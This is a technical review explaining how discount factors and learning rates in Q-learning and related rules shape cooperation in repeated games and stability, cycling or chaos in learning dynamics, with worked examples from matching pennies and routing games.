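# How discount factors and learning rates shape cooperation and stability among reinforcement learners

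## The two parameters, the learning rule and the games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its theory began with a single learner in a fixed environment, such as a maze. When several learners share an environment, such as programs setting prices in the same market, each learner's reward depends on what the others do, and the setting becomes a game in the economist's sense. The learners may end up cooperating, exploiting one another, cycling between behaviours or changing behaviour chaotically, and two numbers in the learning rule strongly influence which of these happens. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), sets how much future reward counts. The learning rate, written α (alpha), sets how far one new experience shifts an existing estimate.

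Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning*, had two learners, Iris and Jerry, play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1, and mutual defection gives each 0. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 1.2, while the cooperator gets −0.2. Defection therefore earns more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With a small α and a large γ, Iris and Jerry maintained a high level of cooperation. Lowering γ alone left a little cooperation. When α alone was raised, cooperation became erratic and then almost disappeared. The payoffs and the 1% rate of random moves stayed the same throughout. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*,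 reproduce the resulting map of cooperation over α and γ as an early landmark of the field.

### The update rule

Iris and Jerry use Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, which corrects a value estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. The learner keeps a table with one number, the Q-value, for every pair of a situation s (a "state") and an action a. The Q-value is the learner's estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that situation. After acting, the learner receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation s′ and revises one entry of the table:

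Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [(1 − γ) r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate among the actions available in the new situation. The first two terms in the bracket form a target, which is a weighted average of the reward just received and the best the learner expects from the next step on. The whole bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between that target and the old estimate. Each update closes a fraction α of this gap.

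The learning rate α controls how fast an estimate moves towards a target that depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 3 and the best next value is 4. With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9, which is 1.9 above the old estimate. At α = 0.1, the learner closes a tenth of that gap and reaches 2.19. At α = 0.5, it closes half and reaches 2.95. With α back at 0.1 and γ = 0, the target is the reward alone, 3, and the new estimate is 2.10.

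If the environment doesn't change, repeating the update many times pulls each Q-value towards a discounted sum of rewards, (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). Each reward counts γ times as much as the one a step earlier. The series 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the planning horizon and shows roughly how many steps matter to the learner. The horizon is 1 step at γ = 0, 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.9, the first ten rewards carry about 65% of the weight and all later ones carry the other 35%. A learner with a low γ is called myopic, or fully myopic if γ = 0, and one with a high γ is called farsighted.

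The learning rate weights past experience, much as the discount factor weights future rewards. After ten further updates of the same entry, an old estimate still contributes 35% of the current value at α = 0.1, but only about 0.1% at α = 0.5. Ding and colleagues therefore describe a learner with a large α as forgetful. A small α averages over many experiences, which filters out luck but makes the learner slow to notice real changes. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (Barfuss, Donges and Kurths, 2019) also builds into its equations that a learner of this type revises only the entry for the action it took in the situation it was in, so its estimate for an action it rarely tries can stay wrong for a very long time.

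Much of the literature, including the work on Iris and Jerry and the simulations in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), omits the factor (1 − γ) in front of the reward. Q-values then grow with the horizon. In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) calculate that endless mutual cooperation at 4 points a round is worth 40 at γ = 0.9, whereas the normalised rule above gives 4. Barfuss and Mann (2021) explain in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty* that the factor keeps values on the same scale as rewards. It does not change which action ranks highest, provided the experimenter scales the starting values too. Other temporal-difference rules differ in the second term of the target. SARSA, for example, uses the value of the action the learner actually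 takes next instead of the maximum.

### Exploration, and a trap in varying γ

A learner that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether it had misjudged the others, so it has to explore by sometimes choosing another action. Under the ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among all actions. The random pick can also land on the action with the highest Q-value, so a learner with two actions and ε = 0.1 plays the one with the lower Q-value 5% of the time, regardless of how large the difference between the two Q-values is.

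The softmax rule takes into account how much the actions' estimated values differ. The learner chooses action a in state s with probability exp(βQ(s, a)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions. The parameter β (beta) is the intensity of choice. At β = 0 the learner picks at random, and as β grows it becomes more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate.

When softmax is combined with the normalised update, raising γ without changing β makes the learner more random as well as more farsighted. Suppose two actions lead to the same next situation, but one pays 1 more than the other. Their correct values differ by 1 − γ. Once a learner with β = 5 has learned these values, it picks the better action 99% of the time at γ = 0, 62% at γ = 0.9 and 51% at γ = 0.99. An experimenter who varies only γ therefore cannot tell whether farsightedness or randomness produced the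 result.

Barfuss and Mann deal with this in some of their experiments by setting β = β′/(1 − γ) and holding β′ constant. The factor (1 − γ) then cancels, so a given difference in immediate reward affects choice equally at every γ. In effect, this restores the unnormalised rule with intensity β′. But when two actions lead to lastingly different futures, the gap between their Q-values does not shrink as γ rises, so the larger β makes the choice between them more deterministic. No convention keeps exploration constant in every respect. ε-greedy choice avoids this difficulty because it depends only on the ranking of the actions.

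### The games

In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the reward of the player who chooses the row. The prisoner's dilemma has four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector, where T > R > P > S. Usui and Ueda use the numbers in brackets.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
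|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R, R (4, 4) | S, T (0, 6) |
| Defect | T, S (6, 0) | P, P (1, 1) |

Most authors also require 2R to exceed T + S, so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma with only two parameters. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector does nothing. Defecting saves a player c whatever the other player does. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) build much of the theory in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* on this game because it lets them express conditions for cooperation in terms of the ratio c/b.

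| Donation game | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c, b − c | −c, b |
| Defect | b, −c | 0, 0 |

In a stag hunt, each player either cooperates by hunting the stag or defects by hunting a hare alone, and does best by matching the other's choice. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither player gains by changing its behaviour alone. Mutual cooperation needs no threat of future punishment, but a player who cooperates alone gets nothing.

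| Stag hunt | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Matching pennies is a game of pure conflict. Barfuss and colleagues describe it as a penalty kick in which the goalkeeper wins if both players choose the same side, and the kicker wins otherwise.

| Matching pennies | Kicker left | Kicker right |
|---|---|---|
| Keeper left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
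| Keeper right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Any predictable choice loses, so the only equilibrium is for both players to play each side half the time. The game is a good test of stability because each player's best reply keeps changing. It also shows why the rescaling of β matters. In a version of the game where the players can swap roles, Barfuss and colleagues found that Q-learners with α = 0.8 cycled at γ = 0.1 and settled at γ = 0.9. They kept β at 5 throughout, so the weight of an immediate reward in the learners' choices, β(1 − γ), fell from 4.5 to 0.5. Some of the stability at high γ may therefore come from more random play rather than foresight.

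### What the learners remember

A stateless learner does not condition its actions on anything, so in the prisoner's dilemma it has just two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The term γ max Q therefore adds the same amount to the target of either action, and the learner cannot represent that defection now brings retaliation later. Even so, stateless Q-learners in the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) switched back and forth between cooperation and defection, and they cooperated a large share of the time when the payoff from joint cooperation was high enough.

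A memory-one learner conditions on what both players did in the last round. It distinguishes four situations (cc, cd, dc and dd, with its own action first) and keeps eight Q-values. Picking the higher-ranked action in each situation gives 16 possible strategies. Usui and Ueda went through all 16 and asked of each whether it is the best reply to itself. Only three of them pass for more than isolated, finely tuned values of the payoffs and γ:

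- All-Defect defects whatever happened in the last round.
- Grim Trigger cooperates if both players cooperated in the last round and otherwise defects.
- Win-Stay Lose-Shift cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects if they did different things.

Tit-for-Tat, which copies the other player's last move, is not on the list because it is not a best reply to itself. After a single defection, two Tit-for-Tat players take turns exploiting each other forever, and either would earn more by forgiving the other. All-Defect is always an equilibrium. The other two strategies are equilibria only when γ is large enough, and the threshold depends on the payoffs.

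### Two readings of γ

Usui and Ueda also let a single learner play against an opponent that always follows Win-Stay Lose-Shift, with the payoffs 6, 4, 1 and 0 from the table. The learner adopted Win-Stay Lose-Shift at γ = 0.9 and All-Defect at γ = 0.2. Defecting on the cooperating opponent gains 2 at once (6 instead of 4) but loses 3 in the next round (1 instead of 4), when the opponent retaliates before returning to cooperation. Discounted by one round, the loss is 2.7 at γ = 0.9, which exceeds the gain, but only 0.6 at γ = 0.2.

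If γ is a preference about time, the myopic learner did not make a mistake, because All-Defect suits a learner that gives little weight to the next round. Economists usually read γ this way, and so do Barfuss and colleagues when they list it among the agent's preferences. They add that researchers favour exponential discounting because it is mathematically convenient and keeps preferences consistent over time. Other objectives, such as reward over a fixed number of rounds or hyperbolic discounting (which falls off steeply at first and then slowly), need their own learning rules.

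The answer changes if γ is a setting of the algorithm, which an engineer may adjust to improve results on some other measure, commonly the average reward per round. Against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, All-Defect alternately earns 6 and 1, an average of 3.5, while steady cooperation earns 4. By this measure the learner with γ = 0.2 did worse. The loss is hard to see from the learner's own values just before it collects the 6, because it then values the alternating stream at about 5.2 on the normalised scale, more than the 4 from steady cooperation. One round later it values the stream at about 1.8, and the two values average 3.5. Barfuss and colleagues prove the general result that, whatever γ is, a learner's normalised values, averaged over the situations it visits, equal its average reward.

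Barfuss and Mann take the second view. They vary γ like any other setting and compare the learned behaviour by average reward. The claim that short-sighted learners can do better than farsighted ones makes sense only on this view, because comparing learners with different values of γ requires a measure that does not depend on γ.

### What counts as success

Reports that learners "cooperate" can refer to quite different findings. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, ask separately whether a cooperative equilibrium exists, how many starting points lead the learners to it, and how random fluctuations affect the outcome. The payoffs, γ and the exploration rate determine whether the equilibrium exists. The learning rate matters only for whether learners reach it and stay there.

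A second experiment by Usui and Ueda shows that a learner can fail to learn the best reply even when one exists. This time the opponent played Grim Trigger, and γ was 0.2, low enough that the best reply is All-Defect, but the learner ended up with Grim Trigger. Its first defection after mutual cooperation made the opponent defect permanently, so mutual cooperation never recurred and the learner could update the Q-value for that defection only once. At α = 0.2, one update moves the estimate only a fifth of the way to its target, so the estimate stayed far too low. When the opponent was made to err in 1% of its moves, cooperation occasionally resumed, and the learner gathered enough experience to learn All-Defect, as the theory predicts.

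Learning can also reach a good equilibrium reliably. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that ε-greedy memory-one learners that start out defecting will move to Win-Stay Lose-Shift if α is small and their initial Q-values are optimistic, meaning well above the true values. The proof covers self-play, which ties the two players' estimates together, so independent learners may not follow the same path.

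Accidental moves also affect whether cooperation lasts. Suppose two players use Grim Trigger with ε = 0.01, so that each plays the lower-ranked action once in 200 rounds. Mutual cooperation ends when either player defects by accident, which takes about 100 rounds on average. It resumes only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens once in 40,000 rounds. The players therefore mostly defect, even though Grim Trigger is a cooperative equilibrium in theory. Two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players recover from a slip in two rounds. Both defect once, and because they chose the same action, both then cooperate.

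The slips also alter the learners' estimates, so strategies never settle permanently if learners keep exploring and updating at constant rates. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measure the share of time that learners spend in cooperative strategies over runs of 200 million rounds, rather than where learning converges. For pricing algorithms, this measure is arguably more useful because the harm to customers depends on how long prices stay high as well as how high they go.

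### Why the other learner is a moving target

Q-learning's convergence guarantees apply to a single learner. Its Q-values converge to the true ones if the environment never changes and the learner keeps trying every action in every situation while α shrinks at a suitable pace. A second learner breaks the first condition. When Iris cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation, her reward and the next situation depend on what Jerry does, and Jerry acts on a Q-table that keeps changing. One update can reverse the order of two entries in that table, so that the same move by Iris earns her −0.2 instead of 1, even though the rules and payoffs are the same. This is called non-stationarity, and it leaves Iris with estimates based on how Jerry used to play.

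Non-stationarity makes the effects of α and γ depend on each other. A farsighted learner relies on a forecast of many rounds, which becomes less accurate the more the other player's behavior changes. If both learn slowly, each behaves roughly the same way for long enough that the other can work out the consequences of its own actions, whereas fast learners with a long horizon are mostly adding up predictions that will soon be out of date. Ding and colleagues explain their map in a similar way, saying that as memory and concern for the future weaken, the players fail to predict each other's actions and defection takes over.

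Theorists have several ways of keeping the opponent's strategy fixed for a time. Usui and Ueda let the players take turns, so that one finishes learning while the other keeps its strategy fixed. Meylahn and Schäfer treat the opponent's current strategy as momentarily fixed and work out the best reply to it, as an idealised guide to where the real, noisy process is heading. Barfuss and colleagues let both players adapt at once but assume that infinitely many rounds pass between updates. This deterministic limit removes the randomness of individual rounds and leaves a system of equations that directly shows the effect of changing α.

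## How the size of the learning step decides whether play settles, cycles or turns chaotic

If two players correct their estimates too strongly, each reacts to behaviour that the other is already abandoning, and play may circle an equilibrium without reaching it. Working out how strong a correction can cause this requires an equation for how behaviour changes from one update to the next. Barfuss and colleagues derive such an equation, called the deterministic limit, for temporal-difference learners that choose actions by softmax.

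### From the update rule to the deterministic limit

A learner's policy is the set of probabilities X(s, a) with which it chooses each action a in each situation s. Under softmax, X(s, a) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)). An update adds α times the temporal-difference error, TD(s, a), to the Q-value, which multiplies that exponential by exp(αβ TD(s, a)). The new policy is therefore

X′(s, a) = X(s, a) exp(αβ TD(s, a)) / Σ X(s, b) exp(αβ TD(s, b)),

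where the sum runs over all actions b.

In a single round, the error depends on what the other player happened to do and on which situation came next. Barfuss and colleagues let the learners play K rounds with fixed policies and then update on the average error. As K goes to infinity, this becomes an average over the other player's policy and over the probabilities of moving between situations. Each part of the error then has a definite value:

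- The reward becomes R̄(s, a), the expected reward from action a against the other player's current policy.
- The best next value becomes its expectation, M(s, a). The true Q-values of the current policies replace the learner's estimates here, because infinitely many rounds would be enough to learn them.
- The old estimate Q(s, a) becomes (1/β) log X(s, a), which follows from solving the softmax formula for Q. This leaves an unknown constant, but it is the same for every action and cancels in the fraction.

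Putting the parts together gives the update for Q-learning:

X′(s, a) is proportional to X(s, a)^(1−α) × exp(αβ[(1 − γ)R̄(s, a) + γM(s, a)]).

The learning rate α multiplies β in the exponential, so doubling α doubles the response to a given difference in reward. It also sets the exponent 1 − α, which makes the learner forget by pulling its policy towards equal probabilities. If two actions are equally good and the learner plays one of them 90% of the time, an update with α = 0.5 reduces this to 75%.

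Barfuss and colleagues apply the same steps to an actor-critic learner, which stores action preferences and the values of situations separately. The old estimate in its error is the situation's value, which is the same for every action, so it cancels and no forgetting remains. This learner's behaviour therefore depends only on the product αβ, and halving α while doubling β leaves it unchanged.

### What the limit leaves out

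The equations leave out randomness, so they cannot show chance events pushing learners from one equilibrium to another. They also assume that learners know the true values of the current policies, so learners' forecasts are never out of date.

Averaging over a batch also changes the algorithm. An ordinary Q-learner updates one Q-value after each round, whereas a learner with a very large batch updates all of them at once. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) shows that this difference matters even for stateless learners in the prisoner's dilemma. In the batch version, the term γ max Q adds the same amount to both actions' estimates and cancels out, so γ has no effect on behaviour. In the ordinary version, the term enters only the estimate of the action just played, so an action that the learner plays 90% of the time receives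 it nine times as often as the other action.

Goll and colleagues built a second deterministic model that includes these update frequencies, and in it raising γ turned a stable outcome into a permanent oscillation. They report that the batch equations agree well with simulations at batch sizes of about 1,000 to 10,000 but not at smaller ones. Results from the deterministic limit are therefore most reliable for learners that collect a lot of experience before each update.

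Many theorists simplify further by letting α shrink to zero while speeding up time, which turns the separate steps into a smooth flow. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the random learning process follows this flow over any fixed, finite period. This does not guarantee that it will do so in the long run, and a smooth flow cannot overshoot, so theorists have to work out the effect of a large step separately.

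### When a discrete step settles

When the players' policies are close to an equilibrium, each update approximately multiplies their deviation from it by the matrix I + αJ, where I is the identity matrix, α is the step size, and J describes how each player's deviation drives changes in both players' policies. Learning settles if repeated multiplication shrinks every small deviation. This requires every eigenvalue of I + αJ to have an absolute value below 1, which *Native quantum games from interacting discrete-time quantum walks* (2026) states as a general condition for gradient learners.

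Let J have the eigenvalues −d ± iω. The number d measures damping, the tendency of deviations to die out. The number ω measures rotation, which arises when one player's deviation drives the other's and the other's drives it back. One update multiplies the size of a deviation by the square root of (1 − αd)² + (αω)². This is below 1 exactly when

α < 2d / (d² + ω²).

With damping d = 0.1 and ω = 1, the limit on α is about 0.198. Deviations shrink by 0.5% per update at α = 0.1 and grow by 1.5% at α = 0.3. Without damping (d = 0), they grow at every constant α above zero, and a smaller step only slows the growth. With ω still at 1, they double in about 139 updates at α = 0.1 and about 13,900 at α = 0.01.

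For a given rotation ω, the largest permitted α rises with the damping d until d equals ω, then falls. With strong damping and no rotation, the condition becomes α < 2/d, and a learner that violates it jumps past the equilibrium to the other side.

In matching pennies with a single state, the damping comes from forgetting. In the deterministic limit of Q-learning, forgetting contributes damping of d = 1, while the conflict between the players contributes ω = β(1 − γ)/2. Actor-critic learners do not forget, so d = 0 and they cannot settle at the equilibrium, where each player chooses heads half the time, at any constant learning rate.

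### Two-state matching pennies

Barfuss and colleagues tested their equations on the version of the game in which the players swap roles. Player 1 starts as the goalkeeper. If it jumps left, it becomes the kicker in the next round, and when it kicks right, it becomes the goalkeeper again. Player 2 does not affect the swaps, but both players always know their roles. With β = 5, the outcomes from one starting point were as follows.

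| γ | α | Q-learning and SARSA | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | Settle at half and half | Apparently chaotic |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | Limit cycle | Stuck in a one-sided outcome |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | Settle at half and half | Apparently chaotic |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Settle at half and half | Apparently chaotic |

Play in a limit cycle repeats the same loop forever, while chaotic play never repeats, and tiny differences in starting policies grow until the resulting paths are unrelated. Barfuss and colleagues measured this growth with the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in chaotic systems, and found positive values for the actor-critic learners. In the one-sided outcome, player 1 won every round and player 2 could not respond, because one of its probabilities had reached exactly 1. The exact update never brings a probability to 1, so this probably happened because of the computer's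 limited numerical precision.

The stability condition explains the pattern for the other two learners. Near the half-and-half equilibrium, small changes in policy barely alter the value of being in either role, so each role behaves like a separate one-state game. At γ = 0.1, ω is 2.25 and the learners settle only if α is below 0.33, which rules out 0.8 but not 0.02. At γ = 0.9, ω is only 0.25 and the learners settle at every α up to 1. For α = 0.8, the formula predicts that cycling stops at γ = 0.51, and Barfuss and colleagues observed that it stopped slightly above 0.5. The calculation is exact for SARSA. The maximum in Q-learning adds another term, but the two learners behaved almost identically in the simulations.

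In this formula γ appears only in the product β(1 − γ), so if β rose in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the largest safe α would be the same at every γ. Near the equilibrium, then, the stability at high γ comes entirely from more random play.

Each player's reward over the cycle still averaged about 0.5, the same as at the equilibrium. The slow learners took roughly 600 updates to reach that equilibrium. Q-learners with α = 0.8 also cycled from one starting point in the two-state prisoner's dilemma that Barfuss and colleagues examined.

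Foresight can also cause instability. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, study actor-critic learners in the limit of very small steps, where overshooting is impossible. They prove that, without exploration, learning preserves a weighted volume. A set of starting policies may stretch and fold but cannot shrink to a point, so no equilibrium in which the players mix all their actions can attract all nearby policies. In two-state matching pennies, raising γ turned periodic orbits into orbits that almost repeat, and then into chaos. Rescaling these learners' rewards changes only their speed, so more random play cannot explain the instability here. An exploration bonus restored stability by making preferences decay, which has the same effect as forgetting. An equilibrium becomes stable once the strength of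 this bonus exceeds the rate at which small deviations would otherwise grow.

Whether chaos requires large learning steps depends on how many numbers it takes to describe the players' behaviour. If a single number describes everyone's behaviour, only a large step can produce chaos. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) cites a classical theorem that rules out chaos in smooth two-dimensional flows. Two-state matching pennies has four dimensions, one probability per player and role, so even tiny steps can produce chaos.

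### Traffic between two routes

Congestion games provide one-dimensional examples. In these games, the cost of a choice rises with the number of people who make it, as when drivers choose between two roads. The theorems about them concern multiplicative weights, a relative of Q-learning in which each player multiplies the probability of an action by a factor that falls exponentially with the action's cost. This amounts to the softmax update above without forgetting. The players also learn the cost of the road they did not take, and they have no table of Q-values or discount factor.

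Let x be the share of traffic on the first route, b its share at equilibrium, N the total traffic and η the learning rate. If each route's cost is proportional to its traffic and the two cost coefficients add up to 1, the share after one update is

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))), with a = Nη.

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues prove in *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019) that the equilibrium becomes unstable once a exceeds 2/(b(1 − b)). This matches the earlier stability condition α < 2/d, with a as the step and b(1 − b) as the damping. For two identical routes the threshold is a = 8, so with η = 0.01 the equilibrium is stable up to 800 units of traffic. Halving η doubles this limit, but no constant η keeps the equilibrium stable for every population size.

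This happens because all drivers react to the same information at once. With identical routes and a = 20, if 60% of drivers start on the first route, only 17% are on it after one update and 99% after the next. The share eventually alternates between about 0.7% and 99.3%. As a grows, the average cost approaches twice the optimum, the worst possible value. The share on the first route still averages exactly 50% over time, which is the equilibrium share, so average traffic alone would wrongly suggest that the drivers had settled there.

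Chotibut and colleagues prove that if the routes differ, a large enough population always leads to Li-Yorke chaos. This means that there is an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often. A cycle of length three is enough to prove this kind of chaos. *Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (Avramopoulos, 2014) gives a small example with costs x and 10x and a learning rate of 5. According to the threshold formula, the equilibrium in this example is unstable at any rate above 2.2.

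*Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) proves that even two players choosing between two identical resources can fall into a cycle of length two. The players' learning rate in this example corresponds to a = 10, just above the threshold of 8. The paper also proves that chaos can occur when costs are unequal, and that a slightly different rule converges in every congestion game. This rule multiplies each probability by 1 minus the learning rate times the cost. That factor must stay positive, so the permitted learning rate falls as costs rise.

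Learning can be Li–Yorke chaotic even when play from a typical starting point is not erratic, because the set of starting points that the definition requires may be very small. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the theorems to a wider family of learning rules and shows that a stable equilibrium and chaos can exist in the same game. *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events* (2026) describes simulated paths that look chaotic for a long time before they settle into a regular pattern.

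### How forgetting changes the outcome

*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) adds forgetting to the traffic model by replacing x with x^(1−σ) and 1 − x with (1 − x)^(1−σ) in the update. The parameter σ runs from 0 (perfect memory) to 1 (only the last round counts). This change brings the rule much closer to the deterministic limit of Q-learning, in which α takes the place of σ. The paper calls σ a discount factor, but σ discounts past costs and is unrelated to γ.

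Forgetting can prevent chaos. When 40% of traffic uses the first route at equilibrium (b = 0.4), raising a leads to chaos if there is no forgetting (σ = 0). At σ = 0.25, chaos begins at a much higher a, and at σ = 0.5, play becomes no more complex than a cycle of length two. In general, a large a produces such a cycle if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ), and chaos if b lies outside this range. At σ = 0.5, the range is from one third to two thirds, which includes 0.4.

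Forgetting also moves the resting point away from the equilibrium towards an even split, and makes that point unstable at a lower value of a. For identical routes, the threshold falls from a = 8 with perfect memory to 6 at σ = 0.5 and 4 at σ = 1. Forgetting helped players settle in matching pennies because it countered rotation, but traffic has no rotation, so the extra damping only adds to the overshoot.

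Researchers mostly rely on simulation to test whether Q-learners behave like related learning rules. In *Learning Dynamics of the Influencer's Game in Resource Landscapes* (2026), players compete for resources by choosing positions. Three players kept cycling both when they followed the gradient of their rewards and when they used independent Q-learning. The two methods lost stability at somewhat different points, so the threshold for one is only a rough estimate of the threshold for the other.

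### Learning rates that adapt

If a constant learning rate fails, learners might vary it during play. Bowling and Veloso's "win or learn fast" rule uses a high rate when a player is losing and a low one when it is winning. A player is winning if its current strategy earns more than its equilibrium strategy would against the same opponent.

Matching pennies shows why this works. Suppose the keeper jumps left too often and the kicker also shoots left too often, so the keeper is winning. The keeper now wants to jump left even more, moving further from the equilibrium, while the kicker wants to shoot right more often, moving closer to it. The winner's slow learning rate limits the move away, and the loser's fast rate speeds up the move back. In the smooth approximation near the equilibrium, a losing rate four times the winning rate halves the deviation every quarter turn, so play spirals inwards.

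Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, note that this rule stabilises learning in all two-player, two-action games. But each player must already know an equilibrium strategy, which restricts the rule to small games. For larger games, most of the positive results are experimental.

The paper's own theorem concerns drivers choosing between two routes. They keep a running average of the cost difference between the routes, weighted by past learning rates. Within fixed bounds, they raise their learning rate when the routes look equally good on this average and lower it when one looks better. Chaos still occurs in large populations because the rate approaches a constant, the highest value allowed. The weighted cost differences add up to the total change in the drivers' preferences, which stays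 bounded, so the average tends to zero as the number of rounds grows. The routes therefore look equally good in the long run, even while traffic swings wildly between them. The theorem does not cover "win or learn fast", which uses a different signal.

Shrinking the learning rate toward zero eventually brings *a* below the threshold, but this can take a very long time. If the rate falls as 1/√n after n rounds and *a* starts at 100 times the threshold, the system needs 10,000 rounds to become stable. Chotibut and colleagues show that a slowly growing population can keep the system chaotic forever, even as the learning rate shrinks.

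### Learning at different speeds

Another remedy is to let some quantities change much more slowly than others, so that the fast learner faces an almost stationary problem. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Leslie and Collins applied this idea to independent Q-learners by giving each player its own learning rate, which breaks the symmetry that sustains cycles. They proved convergence in two-player zero-sum games (where one player's gain is the other's loss), two-player collaboration games and matching pennies with many players.

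Giving the learners unequal rates does not by itself make play settle. In undamped matching pennies, constant rates α₁ and α₂ affect stability just as a common rate of √(α₁α₂) would, and deviations from equilibrium still grow. The convergence proofs assume that the rates shrink over time and that one becomes negligible relative to the other.

Players with different learning rates have to agree in advance on who learns slowly. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having every player update its Q-values quickly and a separate estimate of each state's value slowly. The slow estimate keeps the future part of the payoffs nearly fixed while the Q-values adjust to the opponent's current behaviour. Players also divide the learning rate by the probability of the action they took, so that the Q-values of all actions update equally fast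 on average. They see only the current state and their own actions and rewards, and need not know that an opponent exists.

Sayin and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the equilibrium values if exploration dies out slowly enough and the game keeps returning to every state. If some exploration remains, the estimates end up close to those values. The theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. In a simulation with five states, three actions and γ = 0.6, the fast rate after n visits to a state was 1/n^0.9 and the slow rate was 1/n. These rates separate very gradually, and after a million visits the fast rate is only four times the slow one.

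### Why a high γ can require smaller steps

Without the normalising factor (1 − γ), a lasting change in behaviour alters Q-values by up to 1/(1 − γ) times the change in reward per round. Learners that do not forget then respond up to 1/(1 − γ) times as strongly. If both d and ω grow by this factor, the largest safe α shrinks by the same factor, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would reduce it tenfold.

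The proof by Sayin and colleagues contains a much stricter condition. Dividing α by the probability of a rarely chosen action could produce a step larger than 1, so they cap the step at 1. The cap can never apply when α is below exp(−2D/τ) divided by the number of actions, where τ is the inverse of β and D is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. With two actions, τ = 1 and a largest reward of 1, this bound is about 0.003 at γ = 0.6 and one billionth at γ = 0.9. The bound covers the worst case, and larger steps may well work. Part of the drop occurs because Q-values are larger at higher γ, which makes a softmax learner with a fixed β explore less.

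The error that remains under permanent exploration also grows with γ. The bound on this error contains a factor of at least 15 at γ = 0.6, 210 at γ = 0.9 and about 20,000 at γ = 0.99. Because Q-values grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the roughly hundredfold increase in the bound from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 is only about tenfold relative to their size.

The update rule also affects which step sizes work in practice. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) compares two methods that adjust policies directly, in games where a single function tracks every player's incentive to change its policy. One method failed to converge with a step size of 0.001, while the other converged at 0.002 and did better still at 0.005.

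## How much the future must count before cooperation can hold

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player that defects now may lose the other player's cooperation later. The gain from defecting comes before the loss, so the threat deters only a player that gives enough weight to later rewards. This argument, which is much older than the study of learning algorithms, gives a minimum discount factor γ for each cooperative strategy.

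### Two thresholds

Suppose two players that both follow Win-Stay Lose-Shift have been cooperating, and one of them defects once before returning to the strategy. It earns T in that round instead of R. Both players then defect for one round, earning P, and go back to cooperating. Only two rounds differ from steady cooperation, and the defection does not pay if

R + γR > T + γP, which means γ > (T − R)/(R − P).

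Between two Grim Trigger players, one defection ends cooperation for good. The defector loses R − P in every later round, and the condition becomes

R/(1 − γ) > T + γP/(1 − γ), which means γ > (T − R)/(T − P).

In the donation game, where a cooperator gives up c so that its partner receives b, the lowest discount factor γ that sustains cooperation is c/(b − c) against Win-Stay Lose-Shift and c/b against Grim Trigger. With b = 3 and c = 1, these thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3, so a player with γ = 0.4 cooperates with Grim Trigger but defects against Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Defecting on a cooperator gains the player 1 immediately. Against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, it then loses 2 in the next round, which is less than the gain once discounted to 0.8. Against Grim Trigger, it loses 2 in every later round, for a discounted total of about 1.33, which exceeds the gain.

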